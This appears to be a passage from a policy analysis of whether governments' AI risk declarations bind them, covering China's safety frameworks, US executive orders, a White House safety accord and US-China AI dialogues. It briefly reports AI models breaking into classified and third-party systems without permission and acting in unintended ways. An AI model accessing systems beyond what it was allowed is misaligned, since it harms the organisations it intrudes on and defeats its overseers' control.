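Dropped promises may also do harm that no single government bears. Floridi compares international statements on AI to a currency. Printing too much money reduces what each note can buy, and in his view, governments that keep issuing urgent declarations without enforcing any reduce the influence of the next one. He calls this the crying wolf effect. Csernatoni had made a similar but less theoretical complaint in 2024, calling AI summits a "governance spectacle" that could obscure the need for enforceable rules.

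Floridi does not think all non-binding statements do this. Some lead towards law, as decades of voluntary frameworks on data protection did before the EU's privacy regulation. Others replace it. He offers four signs that a statement belongs to the useful kind:

- it has an expiry date or a review;
- it describes itself as preparation for a binding agreement, with a timetable;
- it gives particular duties to identifiable actors;
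- it requires some monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of these signs is almost certainly a substitute for action, and he judges that the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi declarations are mostly such substitutes. The signs do not guarantee success. Biden's order named responsible officials and required reports, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

Researchers have measured a crying wolf effect in other fields. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. People there had learned to doubt that a tornado was coming, but nobody has shown the warnings about AI to be false. Repeated inaction on AI should instead weaken people's belief that the government will do anything, and they can lose that belief while becoming more worried about the danger.

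Britain in late 2026 is a partial example. The day after Burnham's speech on the tipping point, Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, answered his proposals with "Principles are not laws". Khan did not dispute the danger, and the Commons committee took it seriously enough to demand legislation. These responses go against another of Floridi's claims, that declarations create a false sense of security and so reduce the pressure for real rules. But that autumn's incidents probably raised the pressure more than any speech did, so the British case cannot settle the matter.

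Floridi says he would be wrong if successive declarations were found to have made binding agreements more likely. The Helsinki Final Act, with its review meetings, counts somewhat against him, because Soviet citizens found it useful after the United Nations covenants had not helped them. The AI summits began only three years ago and have produced no binding agreement.

If Floridi is right, each empty statement makes entrapment less likely, because audiences that don't expect action are less likely to object when none follows. The next test will be in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Burnham has promised to use it to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code". His party's manifesto will be three years old by then, and foreign negotiators will be able to ask why he wants them to agree to measures he has not passed at home.

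## Who has used official AI risk language inside the United States and China

Critics at home, like foreign negotiators, can question a government's consistency. Soviet citizens made more use of the Helsinki Final Act than most foreign ministries did, and a senator, a judge or an official in a rival ministry could use an official warning about AI in the same way. If no one does, a government can stop mentioning a commitment it regrets.

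People inside a country can use their government's statements in two ways. A statement can give them licence, or political cover for a policy they already want. For example, an engineer who asks for money to test AI systems runs less risk, and will probably get a better hearing, if the head of government has just called for AI safety. A statement can also constrain officials who would otherwise block the policy. This constraint is entrapment, and licence is not. Licence can still change what a government does, but only if someone inside the system already wants the change.

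### From a party resolution to a technical framework

Resolutions of the Chinese Communist Party usually contain little detail. Ministries, standards bodies and university experts supply it afterwards, and they can take a phrase from the leadership as permission to start. An expert who thinks China is neglecting the dangers of AI can present a proposal as carrying out the party's decision, which is much safer than presenting it as criticism.

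In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held a plenum, a full meeting at which it sets long-term policy. The resolution included some 300 reforms, among them a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The promise appeared in a passage on public safety, near items on food, medicines and biosecurity. It was general, with no deadline, no responsible agency and no mention of loss of control.

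Two months later TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, released the first AI Safety Governance Framework. In September 2025 it released version 2.0 jointly with the national computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that contributors to the new version included leading laboratories, universities, government-linked technical institutes, Alibaba and Huawei.

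Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks and discusses loss of control in more detail than a speech could. A new appendix of principles begins with loss of control and calls for a "human control system" at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", an emergency stop. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese-language commentary that the new version had brought AI's existential risks "into policy considerations".

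The plenum's influence on the framework is an inference from their timing and shared subject. Framework 2.0 says the first version was written to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. If that is accurate, an initiative aimed largely at developing countries also gave Chinese officials a reason to write technical guidance at home. But this explanation may be only a formality, since Chinese agencies routinely credit their work to a leader's initiative.

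Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for domestic use, although both versions came with an official English translation and the regulator's own expert had said that it would help Chinese AI win trust abroad. Their best evidence is that the first version led to domestic standards. The regulator also released version 2.0 during China Cybersecurity Week, a purely domestic event, even though the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later. The intended audience matters because guidance written for foreigners would give Chinese developers little idea of what to expect.

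### How far the Chinese chain reached

Guidance of this kind can quickly become binding in China. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By that autumn, standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Ten days after Framework 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft another standard, which would grade AI risks by a system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its use.

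None of this required developers to keep their models under control. Labels let readers know that a machine wrote an article, which helps to prevent fraud and to censor political content but does little about an AI system that resists shutdown. Sheehan and Singer note that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content.

In October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article comes closest to the plenum's promise because it commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision, though it leaves regulators to decide what supervision should include. It passed about six weeks after Framework 2.0, too soon for the framework to have caused it. Both probably drew on the same instructions from the leadership. TC260's September 2026 framework discussed AI that improves itself, but it was again guidance.

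Official language about loss of control has thus moved from speeches into technical guidance, but no documented step places a binding duty on developers. A rule requiring emergency stops in advanced models, for example, would create such a duty. Even then, a researcher would have to show that the rule was adopted despite resistance inside the government before concluding that the earlier statements had constrained policy.

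### China's policy advocates

A small group had been doing preparatory work for years. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names three leading members: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. All three helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes.

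Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and examined hundreds of Chinese documents to find out how the association was formed. A few Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures then attended the Bletchley summit, and some signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. This made the subject respectable in China, though still less important than economic growth. After Britain and the United States created their institutes, the advocates could argue that China needed a body to talk to them. They launched it alongside the Paris summit.

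The Bletchley declaration therefore helped people in China who were already worried about AI risk to get an institution, though it did not compel Beijing to do anything. A search for broken promises would miss this effect, which depended on those people's access to the leadership. Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to senior officials, and the association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, where Yao and Xue work.

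They can use this language only within narrow limits. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and the association showed few signs of testing models or setting rules at home. Its members include an institute under the industry ministry that has little background in AI safety and may have been included to represent developers' interests. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

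That order reflects a problem for anyone who wants to turn the permission that official language gives into a constraint on policy. Chinese leaders have called for AI safety, but they have called for rapid AI development more often and backed it with more money. An official who dislikes a proposed test can quote the same leaders against it. Advocates also cannot publicly accuse the leadership of hypocrisy, as Havel did in Czechoslovakia, without losing the access their influence depends on.

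No documented case shows a Chinese ministry or company giving up something it wanted because an expert had quoted Xi on loss of control. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that this never happens, since such arguments take place in private. Minutes of a dispute between the industry ministry and the internet regulator would be far more informative than another published framework.

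### The June 2026 order on early access

American critics can freely accuse a president of hypocrisy, but until 2026 the Trump administration had given them few warnings of its own about AI to quote, because it had mostly dismissed the risks. This changed after Anthropic revealed Mythos in April.

On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government could then ask for access to such a model up to 30 days before its release, but the company could refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating advanced models before deployment.

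The order resembles the Biden policy that Trump had revoked. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, wrote that it "closely mirrors" Biden's reporting requirement, except that Biden's was mandatory. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as a notable turn away from the administration's earlier approach. Yet Trump did not present it as a correction. The order's opening section says America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and it praises Trump for removing Biden's constraints.

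The order's text changed after technology executives and some of Trump's advisers objected to an earlier version. According to CIO Dive, a trade news site, Trump had been due to sign that version on 21 May. It allowed up to 90 days of review, which the objectors said was too long. Trump cancelled the signing, telling reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" to innovation. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser who had been the White House AI czar until March, then secured the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary, although others wanted it compulsory.

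Sacks and an economic official, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for the clause saying that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale, but according to Tech Policy Press, both the May draft and the final order ruled out that approach. The officials' comparison had lasted only weeks, and nobody appears to have penalised them for it.

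Within two weeks, the government had restricted an AI model anyway. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The licensing clause did not prevent the ban because it says only that one section of the order creates no licensing power, and the government has other powers. The clause therefore promised less restraint than some companies had thought when they welcomed it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, had already pointed out that the same section sets up the structure for a compulsory review system.

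A national security memorandum gave the military firmer instructions. It states that "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, "shall be implemented" across national security agencies, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Congress could ask officials whether they had complied, so the memorandum is easier to invoke than a voluntary scheme, though much of the evidence of compliance will be secret.

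### What American critics have quoted

Democrats made the clearest domestic use of the administration's record on the day of the June order. According to CIO Dive, they pointed out that Trump's team had previously rejected some of the order's main provisions. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the "course correction" but said it could not undo "the years wasted" on dismantling cybersecurity protections.

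Warner was shaming the administration for its earlier lack of concern, not for failing to act on an old warning. He was also responding to an order Trump had already signed, so his words cannot explain why Trump signed it.

Commentators had made a similar point in May, while the administration was still drafting. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press opinion, quotes Mike Masnick of TechDirt, who mocked Trump for calling things stupid and later finding them "structurally necessary". Masnick also pointed out that Trump's supporters in the technology industry had attacked Biden for arranging voluntary tests. The criticism may have embarrassed a few investors, but the changes to the draft that month all favoured industry.

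State legislators have borrowed federal language without using it against anyone. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, and its list of catastrophic risks includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." Trump had revoked Biden's order before the law passed. The similarity suggests that a withdrawn federal policy can still license state action by giving legislators a ready-made definition.

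A court could hold the government to an old statement more directly. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may change its policy but must acknowledge the change. If the new policy contradicts facts the agency found earlier, it must also explain why. If an agency weakened a rule that rests on its findings about AI risk, a challenger could therefore quote those findings. The principle did not help defenders of Biden's order, because it applies to agencies rather than the president, and the Commerce Department had never issued a final reporting rule.

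The quotations described here come from a senator's statement and from published commentary, and none of them shows an official backing down. Hearing transcripts and legal briefs would reveal more, because in them an official or a government lawyer has to answer. One exchange in which an official abandoned a position after a senator read out the official's own warning would be better evidence of entrapment than any number of critical articles.

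### The White House accord and its deadlines

Trump's most quotable commitment came on 29 September 2026, when he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

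1. monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work;
3. have an independent outsider assess them;
4. have an independent committee of the board oversee the process and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord created no legal duties. It said that turning the measures into "laws or regulations" might eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes him calling the accord "almost like a constitution" and saying "I signed it as president".

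The signatories disagreed about what the accord had started. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's wording makes it easier to demand more of the government later, while Sacks's gives the government an excuse if something goes wrong, because the companies will already have accepted the blame.

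The accord originally contained no dates. They came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, it also includes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President Vance, despite his speech in Paris. On 3 December it agreed deadlines with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which the White House then published on social media. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company is to do:

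| Deadline | Commitment | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, once the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Hardly, unless the company publishes them |
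| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Hardly, because "aim" excuses delay |

The dates make the accord much more definite. In nine weeks, a general duty gained some requirements that a journalist could check with a phone call. The EU's vague welcome to Central Europe also became a promise with conditions, but more slowly, and the Central Europeans pressed for every step. There is no sign that critics forced the change to the accord. The requirements also mostly set dates for starting work. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one in December and learn nothing from the audit for a year.

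### Can critics hold the administration to the accord?

Critics quickly began using Trump's phrase against him. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) eight days after the signing. He objected that the accord lets AI companies decide how much oversight they will have. Wheeler quoted official language to demand more than the government wanted to give, but this has not yet produced a concession.

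However, the accord mainly commits the companies. If OpenAI fails to hire an auditor by the end of December, it will have broken its word, but Trump never promised to punish a company that did so. Critics would have to argue that a president who calls a document "morally binding" and signs it in his official capacity owes the public some response when a signatory ignores it. Many people would find that persuasive, but Trump could answer that the accord was meant to let companies police themselves.

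The companies are easier to hold to their promises. American regulators can treat a false public promise as deceiving customers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safeguards. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so claiming an audit that never took place could expose it to such lawsuits. If the companies comply for these reasons, the accord will have changed their behaviour without entrapping the administration.

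The newly elected Democratic majorities in Congress take their seats on 3 January 2027, between the two deadlines, and will then be able to summon executives and officials. They could ask Clayton which companies missed which deadline and what he did about it. His answer might create a new, more specific commitment. The third condition still looks doubtful, because Trump has rarely cared about Democratic disapproval. He may care more about Republican voters, or about an accident that makes the accord look foolish.

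### Why oversight returned in 2026

Most accounts attribute the change to Mythos. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, as summarised in The Week, named three causes: the model's hacking abilities had alarmed security officials, other countries had begun to draft their own rules, and Sacks had lost his post as AI czar in March. She did not list earlier American warnings about AI, but officials might not have mentioned them even if they had mattered, since few politicians admit to acting out of embarrassment.

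Persuasion (2026), an online magazine, reports that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, confirmed that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. That was enough to alarm officials, and a government would want early access to such a model whatever it had said about AI risk in 2023.

The two explanations predict different things, so the record offers some way of choosing between them.

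| Evidence | If earlier warnings were the cause | If new capabilities and incidents were | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Policy changes after critics quote the warnings | Policy changes after Mythos | Trump signed about two months after Mythos |
| Subject of the June order | The risks in those warnings, including loss of control | Hacking | Hacking |
| Changes to the draft | Towards what critics demanded | Towards whatever officials thought the threat required | Review period cut from 90 days to 30 to satisfy industry |
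| Reasons officials gave | Consistency or keeping a promise | A new danger | "new national security considerations" |

The timing is the strongest evidence. Critics could quote Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration as easily in 2025 as in 2026, yet for over a year the two documents did not stop the administration from removing oversight. Something new must have happened in spring 2026, and Mythos is the obvious candidate. The changes to the draft fit neither explanation well. They suggest that once the threat had put oversight on the agenda, industry had more influence than critics over how strict it would be.

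The accord follows the same pattern. Mascellino connects its wording on unintended hacking to disclosures by three of the companies that signed it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents during tests. Basu likewise presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. Unlike the June order, the accord covers alignment and models acting in ways nobody intended. The administration has therefore come closer to the subject of the Bletchley Declaration, after models had already behaved that way.

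Earlier policy may still have affected the form of the response. The government's testing centre had worked with AI companies for years, under Biden and then Trump, and in early May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It later removed the announcement without explanation. Officials who needed a plan quickly could extend an existing arrangement rather than invent one. If so, Biden's words and institutions were useful to people who had decided to act for other reasons, much as Bletchley was to Fu, Yao and Xue.

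Internal papers from March to June 2026 could help show whether entrapment occurred. It would become plausible if they showed aides warning Trump that refusing to test Mythos would contradict something he or his officials had said. Papers that discussed only the model's abilities and technology companies' objections would count against it. If a government that had never warned about AI responded similarly to Mythos, that would also suggest that the warnings weren't necessary to produce the US response.

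The accord's deadlines offer a clearer test than the June order did. If a company misses a deadline when there has been no new incident or alarming model, and the administration acts only after critics quote Trump's phrase "morally binding" back at it, his words will be the most likely cause. If the administration waits to act until after the next break-in, the incident will again be the better explanation.

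## Whether negotiators can use AI risk statements against each other

The White House accord is mainly a promise to Americans. The United States and China have also made promises about AI to each other, and a diplomat who thinks the other side has broken one can say so at the next meeting. Since November 2023, the two countries' leaders have reached some agreement on AI at five meetings. Yet there are almost no public cases of either government confronting the other with its earlier statements about AI risk, and none is known to have changed a policy.

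### One round of talks, then two years without any

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Both governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks earlier, which may have made the talks easier to justify. But the main purpose of the meeting was to repair relations after a bad year. Biden and Xi also agreed to resume military contacts that China had broken off in August 2022.

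American and Chinese officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two sides had different aims. China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, with technology agencies in support. The ministry seems to have valued the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had once valued talks on climate change. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated AI as a matter of national security. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Neither side accused the other of breaking a promise about AI risk, since they had made hardly any.

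The Geneva talks led to no second round. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then held no official dialogue for more than two years while incidents involving advanced systems multiplied. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, was criticising both governments. The Bletchley promise to "intensify and sustain" cooperation was on record throughout. Neither government is known to have used it to bring the other back to talks, and neither suffered any visible penalty for staying away.

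### The promise about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made a more definite promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the two countries' most exact joint statement about AI, because it covers a single decision and rules out giving it to a machine.

Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise, and six months later Xi did. Dean was asking for a new commitment, so this does not count as entrapment. Xi's 2023 initiative had already called for AI to remain "always" under human control, so refusing would have been awkward, but there is no public record of an American negotiator using that earlier statement to press China.

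The Lima promise is clear, but it is a poor test of whether statements constrain governments, because they give up almost nothing by keeping it. The promise is also almost impossible to check, since both countries keep their nuclear command systems secret. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets and still maintain that a human had decided.

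Neither the United States nor China has repudiated the promise in the Lima statement, but both have passed up chances to reaffirm it. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote did not contradict the Lima statement, because the resolution dealt with the whole command system, but it suggests that Washington did not want the UN to develop the promise further.

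A better opportunity came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It did not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, point out that the dialogue has no time frame and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Repeating the Lima statement would have taken only one sentence, so leaving it out is some evidence of a retreat. The evidence is weak, though, because the declaration had just four short points and Putin had taken no part in the Lima statement.

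The closest thing to a renewal came the next day, when Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in an interview that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). This wording is broader than the Lima statement because it covers all military decisions. It is also weaker, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets after a few seconds is "involved" but has little control over the decision.

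China may not agree with Bessent's account. The Chinese report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. An American diplomat who accused China of breaking the understanding could quote only an American official's summary of a private conversation.

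### Two texts from the Washington summit

The official talks resumed under Trump. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (19 May 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. In September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held a weekend of talks in New York as part of the preparations for Xi's return visit. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

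Trump and Xi took very different public positions on AI when they met at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes Xi saying that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. He was repeating a phrase he had used in Shanghai in July, so it committed him to nothing new. Shortly before Xi spoke, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". That gave Chinese diplomats almost nothing to hold him to later, except perhaps his wish to leave AI as it was.

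Both governments then published the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the text China's State Council released.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text | Possible use in a later dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" | A government could argue that an ordinary AI model is not "super" |
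| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agree on its "establishment" | Little, since both accept that it exists |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same | Talking is enough to comply |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Either side could complain if November passed without one |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" | Neither text defines an incident or sets a starting date |

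Apart from the name, the passages are nearly identical, so officials almost certainly negotiated them line by line. This makes them harder to disown than separate announcements. The words "next exchange" imply that one had already taken place, probably the New York talks, which China's state news agency covered under the headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026).

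The White House said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text used "AI" throughout, as did the state news agency's announcement, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). Either China dropped the agreed name within a day or the White House had misdescribed the agreement. This discrepancy was a small test of whether the two sides could hold each other to a promise, and neither government appears to have challenged the other over it.

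The name could cause disputes later. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without discussing a definition. If an AI agent broke into a foreign computer network, a government that wanted to avoid reporting it could claim that the channel was meant for more advanced AI.

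The incident channel could create an obligation more easily than any other part of the agreement, because a serious incident either leads to a notification or doesn't. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could affect national security. The final texts leave out that limit, which makes the promise broader but vaguer. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The messages would presumably be secret, so outsiders would learn that a government had stayed silent only if the other government chose to reveal it.

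China has ignored a crisis line before. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The United States publicized the refusal, but senior military contacts resumed only after the Woodside summit nine months later.

### The exchange due in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November 2026, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Seven weeks after the summit, the two sides had still only "agreed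 to establish" the incident channel.

According to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), Bessent made no commitment in the speech to limit advances in AI and warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". Trump had recently told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", but added that he did not want regulation to leave the United States in second place. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, argued for cooperation in equally general terms at the same event.

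Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", a phrase that does not appear in Xinhua's account. At the APEC meeting the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

There appears to be no public record of a separate session of the dialogue in November. The two governments could say that the presidents' conversation was the promised exchange, since both texts asked only for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither specified who would take part or what they would publish. An outsider cannot tell whether the governments met the agreement's only deadline or missed it without either complaining. The deadline puts little pressure on either government if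 both are content to interpret it loosely.

Xi came closest to invoking earlier statements when he said in Shenzhen that relations depended on "concrete action to implement the consensus" between the two presidents. But he meant their understandings on every subject, so a Chinese diplomat could use the same sentence to complain about chip exports or Taiwan.

### Quoting Beijing's words

People outside government have tried harder than American officials to use Chinese statements about AI risk. A MIRI memo, updated in October 2026, collects more than a dozen from the Chinese government and prominent experts, with a source for each. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, for example, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. Premier Li Qiang called in July 2025 for a global framework on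 AI "as soon as possible".

A collection like this makes a commitment easier to invoke, because officials no longer have to search for it. But the statements differ greatly in how binding they could be. Several come from academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed a call to pause large AI experiments. China's government can say that they spoke for themselves. Most of the official statements ask for international rules without saying what China would accept, so Beijing can honour them by attending a meeting. The memo also quotes the 2023 initiative's support for discussions at the UN but omits its objections to "unilateral coercive measures", which a Chinese negotiator would probably cite in reply.

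MIRI presents the statements as evidence of a "willingness to engage", so its main aim is to persuade Americans that an agreement is possible. The statements may be more useful for putting pressure on Washington in this way than for putting pressure on Beijing. Trump told CBS that China had no restrictions on AI comparable to those his critics wanted, and a president who believes that can easily refuse to restrict American companies. That excuse would be less convincing if members of Congress could show that Xi had repeatedly asked for human control of AI.

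It is unclear whether anyone in government has used the memo. In his reported November remarks, Bessent mentioned neither the memo nor any of the speeches in it. His wording was close to the Chinese phrase about human control, but he presented the idea as an American expectation.

Washington has a good reason not to challenge Beijing over its statements on AI risk. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down and for the United States and China to cooperate on regulation. China's foreign ministry rejected calls to slow the development of advanced models and warned against "fearmongering". An American official could have asked how this fitted with Xi's insistence on keeping AI under control, but Trump also opposed a slowdown and had dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Neither government could press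 the other for more caution without inviting the same demand. The second condition for entrapment, that someone is willing to invoke the commitment, is therefore largely unmet between them.

### How rivals release themselves

The United States and China do not belong to the kind of close community that made EU governments worry about their standing with one another. Each expects the other to pursue its own advantage, and looking unreliable to a rival may even please voters or officials at home.

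Either government can also claim that the other's conduct has released it from its promises. China's 2023 initiative calls for both human control of AI and an end to technological barriers, so China can say that American chip controls broke the bargain first. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that these controls are still in dispute. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened its limits on chip exports again just before the Shenzhen meeting.

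The American version relies on the race with China. In June, Bessent said that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he went further and said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, this would excuse the United States from any promise of caution as soon as China seemed likely to take the lead, even if China had broken no promise of its own.

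Beijing has often suspended talks over unrelated disputes. It stopped climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and stopped arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. If Geopolitechs is right that China values the AI dialogue mainly for its effect on the wider relationship, Beijing could suspend that dialogue over an unrelated dispute too. In Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump for cooperation on AI and warned him in the same conversation to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan.

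So far, however, neither government has used these excuses to end the new dialogue. In June 2026, a month after agreeing to hold it, China placed ten American entities under export controls. It also barred 46 American companies from government purchasing after the Pentagon had listed Chinese technology companies as linked to the military, according to Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a report from a nationalist news site in Shanghai. The September agreement still followed, and Xi called for more coordination despite the November tightening of chip exports. This suggests that both governments currently want the dialogue, but it does not show that they would continue it if they no longer did.

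### What could take the place of a community

Regular meetings can partly make up for the lack of a community. The review meetings after Helsinki forced Soviet diplomats to hear complaints from governments whose values they did not share. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and added to their statements on AI each time. In May they agreed to hold a dialogue. In September they set a month for it and added the incident channel. In November, if Bessent is right, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Leaders who hold frequent meetings need something to announce, which may push them towards more exact promises even when nobody shames them.

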